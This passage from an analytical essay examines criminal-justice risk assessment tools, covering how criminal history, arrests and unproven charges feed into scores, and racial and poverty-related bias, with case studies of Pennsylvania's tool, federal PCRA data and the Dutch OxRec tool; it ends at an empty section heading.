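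Sentencing scholars Julian Roberts and Richard Frase have argued that neither blame nor prevention justifies sentence increases for criminal history as large as those in many American guidelines. In a 2018 review with Rhys Hester and Kelly Mitchell, they added that these increases enlarge prison populations, keep more ageing people in prison as their risk falls, and widen racial disparities.

Existing sentencing law gives some support to counting convictions, up to a limit. It gives little support to counting missed court dates or arrests that did not lead to conviction, which have little bearing on blame for the present crime. It is also largely irrelevant to pretrial release, where the court is not passing sentence.

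A risk score can also make the same conviction count twice in one hearing. For example, a state's guidelines might recommend 12 to 18 months for a first burglary and 24 to 36 months for a third. A defendant's two earlier burglaries would move him into the higher range and also raise his risk score, which could lead the judge to pick 36 months. Pennsylvania's guidelines guard against a similar problem by ignoring an earlier conviction that has already raised the grade or maximum penalty of a later one, but a risk score built on the same convictions can bring the double counting back.

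### Deciding what goes into the record

Designers have to decide which events count as criminal history and for how long. These decisions can change the score that a hypothetical 30-year-old man gets from the invented formula in the first section, which starts at −2 and adds 0.3 for each past conviction. When he was 15, a juvenile court found that he had committed a burglary. He has adult convictions from ages 19 and 27. Four other arrests did not lead to a conviction, though prosecutors filed charges after two of them. He missed a court date 18 months ago.

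| What the designer counts | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adult convictions | −2 + 2 × 0.3 = −1.4 | 20% |
| Adult arrests instead | −2 + 6 × 0.15 = −1.1 | 25% |
| Adult cases charged instead | −2 + 4 × 0.2 = −1.2 | 23% |
| Adult convictions and juvenile findings | −2 + 3 × 0.3 = −1.1 | 25% |
| Adult convictions, plus 0.5 for a recent missed court date | −1.4 + 0.5 = −0.9 | 29% |
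| The same, once the missed date is over two years old and adds 0.2 | −1.4 + 0.2 = −1.2 | 23% |
| Adult convictions from the last ten years | −2 + 1 × 0.3 = −1.7 | 15% |

An arrest has a smaller weight than a conviction because people in this invented population have, on average, two arrests and one and a half charged cases for every conviction. A man with two convictions and four arrests would therefore get 20 percent either way. Counting arrests raises the estimate only for people with unusually many arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Some of them offend and escape conviction, while others live where police make many arrests on weak evidence, and the count does not distinguish between the two groups.

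A designer who counted arrests, the juvenile finding and the recent missed court date would estimate the man's risk at 43 percent, compared with 15 percent under the most lenient choice. Analysts would normally lower the starting value after adding inputs, to keep the average estimate right, but his estimate would still be 38 percent with a starting value of −2.2. Both formulas could be calibrated, because each compares him with a different set of people.

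The two-year limit for missed court dates comes from the PSA. A missed date is an obvious input for predicting whether someone will miss another, but a much weaker reason for a long sentence, since people miss court because of confusion or lack of transport as well as by fleeing.

Old entries can stop counting in two ways, and the Pennsylvania guidelines use both. Under "decay", an entry expires after a fixed time, whatever the person has done since. Most misdemeanour convictions expire this way after ten years. Under "gap", an entry expires only after a crime-free period, which is 15 years from release for most felonies and 25 for crimes of violence. A gap rule rewards good conduct, but a new offence can keep a very old one in the score. Less serious juvenile felonies expire when the person turns 25. The judge may still consider expired entries.

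### Charges that nobody proved

Some tools also use the charges from the current arrest, before a court has tested them. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) measured the effect of using these charges in San Francisco during a trial of the PSA in 2016 and 2017. The police officer who delivers an arrested person to the jail chooses the booking charges, with almost no oversight. An officer who found one illegal gun could book its owner for three. Prosecutors reviewed the charges within about 48 hours, but staff had to produce the PSA report within 24 so that low-risk people could go home quickly. The report therefore relied on the charges the officer had chosen.

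The charges did not affect the PSA's scores for missing court or for new criminal activity, but they could trigger its violence flag. The California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* reports that the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped write the city's rules for turning scores into recommendations. Under those rules, a booking for robbery or any of several other serious crimes automatically produced the recommendation "release not recommended". Charges on a second list, which included arson and misdemeanour domestic violence, raised the recommendation by one level.

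Lum and colleagues matched 1,916 assessments to court records. For the 88 percent in which every charge had been settled, they recalculated the recommendation using only the charges that ended in conviction. The booking charges had produced a stricter recommendation in 27 percent of these cases. They triggered the automatic recommendation against release in 29.4 percent of cases, while the charges that ended in conviction would have triggered it in only 8.7 percent.

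Police may have had good grounds to charge some of the 27 percent, because prosecutors also drop well-founded charges. They may do so when a defendant pleads guilty in another case, for instance, and the main analysis treated such a defendant as having no conviction. Leaving those cases out lowered the figures but did not change the overall pattern. There is also an error in the other direction, because an inflated charge may end in a conviction and look justified. Detention leads some people to plead guilty who would otherwise have avoided conviction, and a high first charge can set the starting point for plea bargaining.

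Much of the effect came from rules that officials could rewrite without changing the statistics. A later version of the PSA turns such rules into optional guidance, but San Francisco was still using the older version at the time of the study.

Unproven charges made the recommendation stricter for 27.2 percent of Black defendants and 27.5 percent of others. They triggered the automatic recommendation against release more often for Black defendants (24.5 percent) than for others (18.1 percent), but this difference largely disappeared from the final recommendations because more of the Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level before anyone considered the charges. If a city relaxed its rules so that fewer people started at or near that level, a racial gap in the effect of unproven charges could appear.

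### How Pennsylvania revised its tool

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk assessment tool for judges. The commission published five proposals, over which it changed how it defined a criminal record. The scales in the *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) used arrests, though the commission was already reworking the data to remove arrests that lower courts had dismissed. By April 2018, the commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) used prior convictions, but it still predicted any new arrest or a return to prison for breaking the rules of release. Later that year, the commission proposed to predict only arrests that led to a conviction, according to WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism*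 (2018).

In the text it finally adopted, the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, the commission said it used convictions instead of arrests to reduce the tool's racial impact, and removed the person's county as an input because many commentators saw it as a proxy for race. It found that the tool was similarly accurate across races and that, where there was a difference, the tool underestimated the risk of Black offenders.

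In other respects the tool defines a criminal record more broadly than the state's guidelines do. It can count juvenile findings that have expired under the guidelines, and it sets no time limit on prior convictions. It also counts as convictions some drug cases in which the court diverted the defendant to probation without a verdict, which the guidelines exclude. A court could therefore treat someone as a first offender when deciding what punishment is deserved and as a repeat offender when assessing risk. That is defensible if old and minor entries still predict risk, but it contradicts the usual claim that the tool counts only what sentencing law already counts.

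The commission also limited the effect of a long record on a defendant. In the *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), it raised the cut-off for high risk from 10 points to 12 on an 18-point scale, reducing the share of people in that category from about 16 percent to under 5 percent. It also stopped showing judges the risk category. The sentencing form now carries only a note recommending more information, which appears for both low and high scores. In the adopted text, the commission rejects any use of the tool to increase punishment.

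The commission approved this version by seven votes to two in September 2019, and the tool took effect in July 2020, according to the commission's *Risk Assessment* page. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group, called the final tool "far better than the earlier versions" but still thought it racially biased. Critics quoted in the Associated Press's *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019) still objected to any use of criminal history. The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* argued that no such adjustment could fully correct skewed data. That seems broadly right, because switching to convictions removes accusations that the courts rejected but still leaves out crimes by people the police never stopped.

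### Harcourt's argument that the record stands in for race

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has made the best-known racial argument against using criminal history. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), he responded to reformers who hoped to shrink American prisons by releasing low-risk prisoners early. He argued that risk predictions, which once drew on many kinds of facts, had come to depend mainly on prior record. Meanwhile, Black Americans had made up a growing share of people sent to prison, and so of people with serious records. Selecting prisoners for release by risk would therefore largely mean selecting them by record, and white prisoners would benefit most.

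A hypothetical prison shows how this could happen. It holds 100 Black and 100 white prisoners, and a tool rates 30 of the Black prisoners and 50 of the white ones as low risk. If the state releases all 80, the prison population falls from 200 to 120, but the Black share rises from 50 to 58 percent. A reformer can point to the 30 Black prisoners who are now free. Harcourt replies that it would be better to send fewer people to prison in the first place. A later article with the same main title, *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (Harcourt, 2015), accepts that the tools give officials political protection when they release someone, but considers the harm to racial justice greater.

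Harcourt argues that criminal history stands in for race and that relying on it will widen racial disparities in prison. One of these claims could be true without the other.

### What the federal data show

Skeem and Lowenkamp tested these ideas on people starting federal supervision between 2010 and 2013. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' office that had developed the PCRA. From 48,475 eligible people, the researchers matched Black and white offenders of the same age, sex and type of offence into 16,537 pairs. They followed everyone for at least a year to see who was arrested.

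They looked for predictive bias, which exists if the same score goes with different arrest rates for different races. They compared a series of regressions, starting with one that predicts arrest from the score alone. If adding race improves the prediction, Black and white people with the same score have different arrest rates. If letting the effect of the score vary by race improves it further, an extra point goes with a larger increase in arrest rates for one group than for the other.

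| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

For arrests of any kind, neither addition made a significant difference by the researchers' strict standard. For violent arrests, an extra point was associated with the same increase in the odds of arrest for both races, but white people had somewhat lower odds than Black people with the same score. Of the PCRA's five areas, only criminal history, taken alone, was associated with similar arrest rates for both races.

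Matching separates the effect of race from the effects of age, sex and offence, but probation officers' actual caseloads are not matched. In the full group of 48,475, white people's odds of any arrest were 19 percent lower than those of Black people with the same score, and their odds of a violent arrest were 26 percent lower. The PCRA therefore showed some bias in practice by overestimating white people's risk of arrest. This is evidence against the charge that it exaggerates Black people's chance of arrest, but it cannot show whether arrest is a fair measure of offending.

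Black people in the matched sample averaged 7.37 on the 18-point scale and white people averaged 6.23, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the gap, and education and employment for 28 percent.

Criminal history accounts for 66 percent of the racial gap in the total score partly because the designers gave it half of the available points. Measured in standard deviations, the gap was almost the same for criminal history (0.34) as for education and employment (0.33). The number of past arrests produced 43 percent of the gap in criminal history, and so about 28 percent of the gap in the whole score, as much as education and employment together. The study does not show how much of that would remain if the PCRA counted convictions instead.

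Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that criminal history is not a proxy for race. Under their strict definition, it would be a proxy only if race were the stronger predictor and criminal history predicted arrest merely because it was correlated with race. Their data rule this out, since the correlation with violent arrest was 0.21 for criminal history and 0.05 for race. They describe criminal history as a mediator, a link in a possible chain from race to criminal history to later arrest, and estimate that it accounts for 76 percent of the association between race and violent arrest.

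Harcourt can accept most of this. Criminal history is a proxy in the looser sense of an input that carries some information about race, although it is a weak one in this sample. The correlation was 0.17, so race accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in criminal history scores. Everyone in the sample had a federal conviction, which may make the two groups' records more alike than they would be among everyone the police arrest in a city. A mediator can also widen disparities, as a proxy can. If Black people have longer records, for whatever reason, a policy that releases people with short records will favour white people. The gap in scores supports that part of Harcourt's argument.

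How much the disparity would grow depends on what the tool replaces. Judges without a tool also look at the record, and sentencing guidelines already give it great weight. In four jurisdictions that Skeem and Lowenkamp cite, the racial gap in the guidelines' criminal history scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that a tool might reduce disparities by giving less weight to the record and more to predictors on which the races differ less, such as drug problems. Starr, a critic of the tools, objects to inputs such as employment and education but accepts the record. A tool built to satisfy her would depend even more heavily on the input that Harcourt, another critic, most wants to remove.

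## Arrest as a measure of offending

Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the PCRA against later arrests, as most evaluations of risk assessment tools do, but a court wants to know who will commit another crime. Many offenders escape arrest, police arrest some innocent people, and many arrests never lead to a conviction. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, estimate that police learn of about one in two violent offences in the United States and make an arrest for about one in five.

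Risk assessment tools use past arrests, or the convictions that followed from them, as inputs, and developers usually set the weights using new arrests as the outcome to predict. An analyst who suspects that an input is biased can remove it and see whether the predictions get worse. Bias in the outcome is harder to detect, because analysts check the finished tool against the same kind of record that its developers used to build it.

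### How a biased outcome passes the usual checks

Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 in each group reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A but 30 percent of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol group A's streets more heavily.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders arrested | 150 | 90 |
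| Measured reoffending | 15% | 9% |

A tool perfectly calibrated to arrests gives group A an average risk of 15 percent and group B 9 percent, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who compares these estimates with later arrests will find that they match exactly. The auditor cannot tell from the arrest records that they omit half of the reoffenders in group A and 70 percent in group B.

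The bias can also pass unnoticed when the tool has no information about groups. Suppose a man from each group has three past arrests. At the same arrest rates, those arrests represent about six offences by the man in group A and ten by the man in group B. If both continue at the same pace, each can expect three more arrests over a similar period. A tool that gives them the same score predicts arrest equally well for both, so a test like Skeem and Lowenkamp's would find no predictive bias, even though the man in group B commits two-thirds more crime. The test cannot detect the difference because the same distortion affects both the arrest record the tool uses and the later arrests it is tested against.

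Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding an input can improve a tool's predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, so a tool fitted to arrest data will give that person a higher score if it uses neighbourhood as an input. But that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime.

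The researchers illustrated the rule with data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The data recorded actual rearrests, but the researchers had to simulate offending. A model that ignored the district of arrest ranked offenders better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, while a model that included the district did better when they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more. Arrest data cannot show which assumption is right, so a developer has to rely on other knowledge of how police work in that county.

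### Drug and traffic offences

Arrest data are most likely to misrepresent offending where police find offences by looking for them. A drug sale has no victim to call the police, so the number of arrests depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they search. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures in which Black Americans make up 29 percent of drug arrests but only 12.5 percent of illegal drug users.

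The number of users may be the wrong baseline for measuring racial disparity in drug arrests. According to *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, Black people were 13 percent of past-year cannabis users but accounted for 23 percent of the drug arrests those users reported and 24 percent of the purchases they made. The disparity disappears when arrests are measured per purchase. The police may still have been biased, since buying outdoors is easier to spot and officers choose which streets to watch. An estimate of bias in drug arrests therefore depends on whether the researcher counts users or purchases.

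Speeding allows a cleaner test because a phone can record a driver's speed whether or not an officer is watching. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) draws on 19.4 million location readings from 222,838 drivers for the rideshare company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely to be cited for speeding than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The finding concerns citations rather than arrests, but it shows that enforcement can differ by race when the conduct is the same.

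*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much unequal enforcement could affect risk scores. It uses the records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, to calculate four scores for each person, then compares Black and white people of the same sex and broad age group who had similar arrests.

Next they simulated the offences missing from the records. They took arrest rates for each type of crime and demographic group from national surveys, then divided the number of arrests by the rate to get the total number of offences. A group with 100 arrests and an arrest rate of 5 percent would have committed 2,000 offences, 1,900 of them unrecorded. If the arrest rate were 10 percent, the same 100 arrests would imply only 900 unrecorded offences. They distributed the unrecorded offences at random within each group, weighted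 towards people with more arrests for that crime, and then matched people again on the new totals.

| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on arrests and simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new criminal activity | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent activity | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3, a British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia's pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

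The gaps are percentages of each score's range, with Black people scoring higher. On the PSA's six-point scale for new criminal activity, the gap grew from about 0.06 to 0.36 of a point. A gap of 0.36 is equivalent to about one Black person in three scoring a full point higher than a white person with a similar history of offending. Zilka and colleagues suggest that drug and drink-driving arrests explain why the gap for new criminal activity is larger than the one for violence.

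The study is better evidence that matching on arrests can hide a gap than of how large that gap is. The researchers applied national arrest rates to one county and had to assume who had committed the unrecorded offences. The Black–white gap persisted when they varied these assumptions, though it was usually somewhat smaller when they used data to estimate the share of crime committed by people with arrest records. Their results for Hispanic people varied too much to support a conclusion.

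### Are arrests for serious violence more reliable?

Defenders of the tools reply that violent crime has a victim who can call the police, and that officers have less freedom to ignore it than drug crime. If so, a tool that predicts violent arrests should be largely free of the distortion in drug arrests.

National figures support much of this reply. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, Beck (2021) compared arrests with the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which a sample of households describe crimes against them, including crimes they did not report to the police. The table covers rape and sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault.

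| | Share of offenders, according to victims | Share of offenders in incidents reported to police | Share of people arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Black | 36% | 43% | 36% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 12% | 21% |

For Black and white people, the differences between victims' accounts and arrests were not statistically significant. Hispanic people made up a larger share of arrests than of the offenders victims described, but some of that difference may arise because victims do not always know whether an attacker is Hispanic.

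Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that, after controlling for conditions such as poverty and neighbourhood crime, the data do not support the idea that Black people commit more violent crime than white people. If this is a claim about overall rates, it conflicts with Beck's figures, in which Black people were about 13 percent of the population and, according to victims' descriptions, 36 percent of serious violent offenders. Poverty and neighbourhood may help explain the difference in offending, but controlling for them does not show that arrests misstate that difference.

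Even so, the match in national shares can hide large differences between places and crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender, the reverse of the gap in drug arrests.

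Geography explained much of the difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The 2021 paper suggests that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records cannot show how much either explanation contributes.

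The 2023 paper, which also used police records, added an estimate of the offences that victims never reported.

| Crime | Reported to police, Black offender | Reported to police, white offender | All offences ending in arrest, Black offender | All offences ending in arrest, white offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 21% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 55% | 51% | 9% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63% | 60% | 25% | 34% |
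| Simple assault | 47% | 45% | 18% | 22% |

The estimates for sex offences are very uncertain. Once Fogliato and colleagues accounted for circumstances such as injuries and whether the victim knew the offender, race made almost no difference to the chance of arrest, except in robbery, where the odds were 23 percent higher for white offenders. They warn that the results depend on which crimes they analyse. Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger, however, compared Black and white people who had committed a crime together, which holds the incident constant, and found that police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender.

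The reply about serious violence is therefore fairly sound for the national comparison between Black and white people, but not for comparisons across cities or types of crime. A tool trained on arrests throughout Tennessee would tend to underestimate violence by people in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. That could favour Black defendants there but harm Black victims, since most of the violence in the 16 states was between people of the same race. A low predicted chance of rearrest for a sex offence is weak evidence that the person will not commit one, because so few of these offences lead to an arrest.

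### What else a tool could predict

Arrests for violent crimes are also rare, so developers have fewer cases from which to estimate the weights. And a tool that predicts only violence does not help a judge estimate the chance of another burglary.

Measuring reoffending by convictions excludes some false accusations. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's memo *Recidive onderzoek* (2026) considers whether to measure reoffending from police data instead of justice records. The police data lack court decisions, so people who are acquitted still count as reoffenders. The police data showed slightly higher reoffending among adults throughout the five-year follow-up, but lower reoffending among juveniles after one year. The ministry postponed a decision until researchers had studied the reliability of the police data further.

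However, courts can convict only people whom the police catch. If courts in the two-group example convict 60 percent of the people arrested in each group, measured reoffending falls to 9 percent in group A and 5.4 percent in group B, and the ratio between the groups stays the same. Counting convictions would close the gap only if courts rejected a far larger share of the cases from group A. Counting convictions would also miss guilty people whose cases fail, and offences committed too late in the follow-up period to have reached a verdict.

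Return to prison is easy to count from prison records, but it combines new crimes with breaches of release conditions, such as missed appointments, and omits new crimes that courts punish with a fine or probation. It can also make a tool's predictions self-fulfilling, because a high score leads to closer supervision, which uncovers more breaches, and the person's return to prison then counts as a correct prediction.

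*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, places more confidence in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as missed court dates and breaches of parole conditions. Missed court dates are a persuasive example because the court knows who failed to appear, although it may not know why. Parole breaches are a weaker one, since an officer who tests for drugs every week will find more breaches than one who tests every month.

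### The missing outcomes of people in jail

None of these choices reveals what a detained person would have done if released. Developers have outcomes only for the people judges released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as censoring, because past bail decisions hide some of the outcomes that the tools are supposed to predict.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical inputs. A judge detains 40 of them because of something the tool does not record, such as a threat to a witness, and releases the other 60. Police later arrest 12 of those 60, so developers estimate the risk at 20 percent for everyone with these inputs. The records do not show how many of the detained defendants would have been arrested if released. The true figure is 32 percent if the judge was right and half of them would have been, but 16 percent if the judge was wrong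 and only 10 percent would have been.

Racial bias in past detention makes this harder to correct. If judges detained Black defendants on weaker evidence of danger than they required for white defendants, the Black defendants they released would be a safer group on average. A tool built from the outcomes of released people could then underestimate the risk of Black defendants as a whole, while heavier policing raised its estimates. Without further evidence, nobody can say which effect is larger.

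Differences between judges supply part of the missing information. Some judges release far more defendants than others, so where a court assigns cases at random, researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to learn how defendants a strict judge would have detained behave after release. This method does not help with defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, and courts most need reliable estimates for these defendants.

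Data on sentenced defendants are incomplete in a different way. Most prisoners are eventually released, so researchers can see whether they are arrested again, but by then they are older and have spent time in prison. A judge choosing between prison and probation needs to know what a person would do on probation, which researchers can't observe for those who were sent to prison.

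## Employment, income, neighbourhood and family as inputs

Police records miss so much crime that a developer may want to consider a person's employment, income, neighbourhood and family as well as past arrests. These facts help predict rearrest, though less well than criminal history does. They are also largely measures of poverty. In 2014 the law professor Sonja Starr made the best-known case against using them at sentencing. By then, courts in at least 20 American states were using risk scores in some or all of their sentencing decisions.

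### Starr's argument

Starr first points out that many of the tools score employment, education, marital status, family background or neighbourhood as well as criminal history. These tools score such factors in every case, whereas a court setting a fine asks about income only to find out what the defendant can pay.

Judges are meant to use the scores, and Starr argues that to the extent they do, a poor defendant will serve longer than a better-off one who committed the same crime and has the same record. The invented formula from the first section shows how large the effect could be. It gives a 40-year-old man with two convictions a total of −1.4, or a risk of 20 percent. If the designer adds 0.4 for being out of work, 0.3 for a low income and 0.2 for living in a deprived area, a man of the same age and record with all three disadvantages has a total of −0.5, or a risk of 38 percent. The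 disadvantages add as much to his total as three more convictions would. Lowering the formula's starting value would reduce both men's totals but leave them 0.9 apart.

The constitutional argument against using income or employment as inputs starts from the premise that a state needs a very good reason to treat poor defendants worse. American courts generally let governments treat rich and poor people differently if there is some rational basis, but the Supreme Court has been stricter about poor people accused of crimes. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a man on probation had lost his job and could not finish paying a fine and restitution, so the trial court sent him to prison. Georgia argued, among other things, that his poverty might lead him into crime. The Supreme Court answered that imprisoning him on that ground would be "little more than punishing a person for his poverty". Starr reads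 this as a rejection of poverty as a predictor of crime. She adds that in its cases on sex and on poor defendants, the Court has refused to let a generalisation about a group justify treating one of its members worse, even if the generalisation is statistically correct.

*Bearden* does not settle whether a risk assessment tool may count poverty, because poverty was the only evidence that Bearden was dangerous, and a tool combines it with a dozen other facts. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court approved the use of LSI-R scores at sentencing but said that a score could not itself count as an aggravating circumstance.

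Starr accepts that reducing crime without filling prisons is an important aim, perhaps a compelling one. Her last premise is that these inputs contribute too little to that aim to justify the discrimination, and she gives three reasons. First, an accurate average for a group leaves great uncertainty about any one member. Second, there is no persuasive evidence that the tools predict better than judges, or better than tools without the disputed inputs. Third, a score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, but a judge needs to know how a particular sentence would change that likelihood.

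Risk scores are uncertain for individuals and don't measure the effect of a sentence. These are reasons to distrust the scores in general, because they apply to every input, including criminal history, whose use Starr accepts. Her case against using poverty in particular depends on the claim that a tool would predict about as well without it. If so, the state gains almost nothing from treating poor defendants worse. Otherwise, a court would have to decide how much extra accuracy could justify the unequal treatment.

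Starr also argues that extra punishment for the poor conveys to the public that "the system is rigged" and concentrates imprisonment among people who already bear most of it. Many supporters of the tools were progressive reformers who hoped that judges would send fewer low-risk people to prison, but she thinks they made a mistake.

### Whether judges do the same without a score

Defenders of the tools reply that judges have always guessed at risk and probably count a steady job or a stable home in a defendant's favour, usually without saying so. They argue that a score would at least make the guess more accurate. Starr answers that the constitutional problem does not disappear because judges already consider these factors. She also doubts that a score merely replaces the judge's guess, because people may give risk more weight when it is presented as a scientific number.

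She tested this with a small randomised experiment. All participants read the same facts about two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime, but only half saw the defendants' risk scores. The facts suggested that the defendant with the higher score was less blameworthy. Participants who did not see the scores gave the longer sentence to the more blameworthy defendant, while those who saw them gave it to the riskier one. The effect was large and statistically significant.

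Starr calls the result tentative, since judges in real cases may behave differently. Participants may have trusted the scores simply because they were numbers, or the scores may have corrected participants who had underestimated the difference in risk. Either way, adding the scores made sentences depend less on blame and more on risk, so the defenders cannot assume that a tool leaves the balance between the two unchanged.

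Evidence from Connecticut supports part of each side's case. *Minding the Gap* (Richardson 2018) combined the state's court records with LSI-R assessments of the same defendants. Defendants' housing, companions, mental health and attitudes were directly associated with the sentences judges gave them, so the defenders' account of ordinary sentencing seems roughly right. Sentences also differed by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status in ways that neither the legal features of the cases nor the LSI-R's risk factors fully explained.

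Next she compared LSI-R scores. Poorer defendants scored higher in total and in each of the tool's ten areas, whichever measure of socioeconomic status she used. By contrast, racial, ethnic and gender groups with similar totals differed considerably from one area to another. Finally, she simulated the sentences defendants would have received if punishment had followed their scores. The resulting disparities could exceed those already in Connecticut, especially in the decision whether to imprison someone.

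The simulation shows what could happen if judges followed the scores closely, which they may not do. But its results suggest that deleting the two questions about money, a common remedy, would not remove the disadvantage of poorer defendants, because they also score higher on everything else, including criminal history, family, companions and leisure. Even the tool Starr would accept, which uses criminal history but no social inputs, would rate poorer defendants as riskier on average.

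The LSI-R's scoring method can make the problem worse because it adds a point for each risk factor, even when the factors overlap. A man who loses his job and moves to a cheaper area may get one point for being unemployed, another for relying on social assistance and a third for living in a high-crime neighbourhood. Regression can allow for this overlap by giving little weight to an input when the others already carry the same information.

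### Needing help and being able to change

Social inputs are also defended as a way to show what help a person needs. But a probation officer can use this information to find someone a course or a place to live without adding it to a risk score. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk assessments, which aim to prevent harm, from needs assessments, which identify help that may benefit the person. When one form serves both purposes, as the LSI-R does, a judge may treat a person's many needs as a reason for a long sentence.

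Defenders also point out that some of these inputs are dynamic, so someone who finds a good job can lower his score. This is an advantage when a probation officer reassesses a person every few months, but much less of one at sentencing, where the court usually sees only one score. A defendant who could not afford bail may have lost his job while in jail awaiting trial, and the state would then be counting against him unemployment that it had helped cause.

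The defence hardly applies to family background. The LSI-R includes questions about a person's relationship with his parents and whether a relative has a criminal record, and some tools include questions about the home he grew up in. An adult can repair a relationship but cannot change his childhood home.

### OxRec, the Dutch probation tool

The Netherlands has the best-documented case of these inputs in daily use. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, in 2016, and the three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined it in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026). Probation officers had to complete OxRec for every suspect or offender they advised on, and they did so more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors and judges received the results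 in the advisory reports.

OxRec as the Dutch use it has thirteen inputs:

| Kind of fact | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Offence and record | Length of detention; violent current offence; earlier violent conviction |
| Personal | Sex; age |
| Health | Alcohol misuse; drug misuse; mental health problems |
| Social | Marital status; education; having a job; income; neighbourhood score |

The tool uses five social inputs and three on the offence and record, and it does not count a person's convictions. A man without work can be at a disadvantage on two of the inputs, employment and income.

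Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total, which a formula converts into the chance of reoffending within one year and within two. The chance of any new offence within two years is classed as low below 30 percent, medium from 30 to 50 percent, and high above 50 percent. For a violent offence, the cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent.

The developers estimated the weights from 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch launch, they tested the tool on 15,401 people from Dutch records of 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The tool also predicted far too much reoffending, so the developers scaled everyone's estimate down until the average was right, without re-estimating the weights. Scaling corrects the average but not any errors in the inputs' relative weights. For example, if having no income was a stronger sign of reoffending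 in Sweden than it is in the Netherlands, the adjusted tool still overstates its importance.

The Dutch definitions also differed from the Swedish ones for eleven of the thirteen inputs. In the Swedish data, having a job meant paid work of at least four hours a month. Dutch officers also counted voluntary work and caring for one's children. The broader definition is arguably fairer to a parent at home, but it means the tool gives unpaid care a weight that the developers calculated for paid work.

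Dutch probation officers could find out what help someone needed without OxRec, because they already used the RISC, a structured questionnaire that covers housing, daily activities, money, relationships, addiction and other areas of life. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, gives the example of an officer who recommends a partly suspended sentence with treatment and a ban on alcohol. Such advice could draw on the RISC alone. Removing income from OxRec would therefore not stop an officer from noticing that a client was in debt.

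### What the inspectors found

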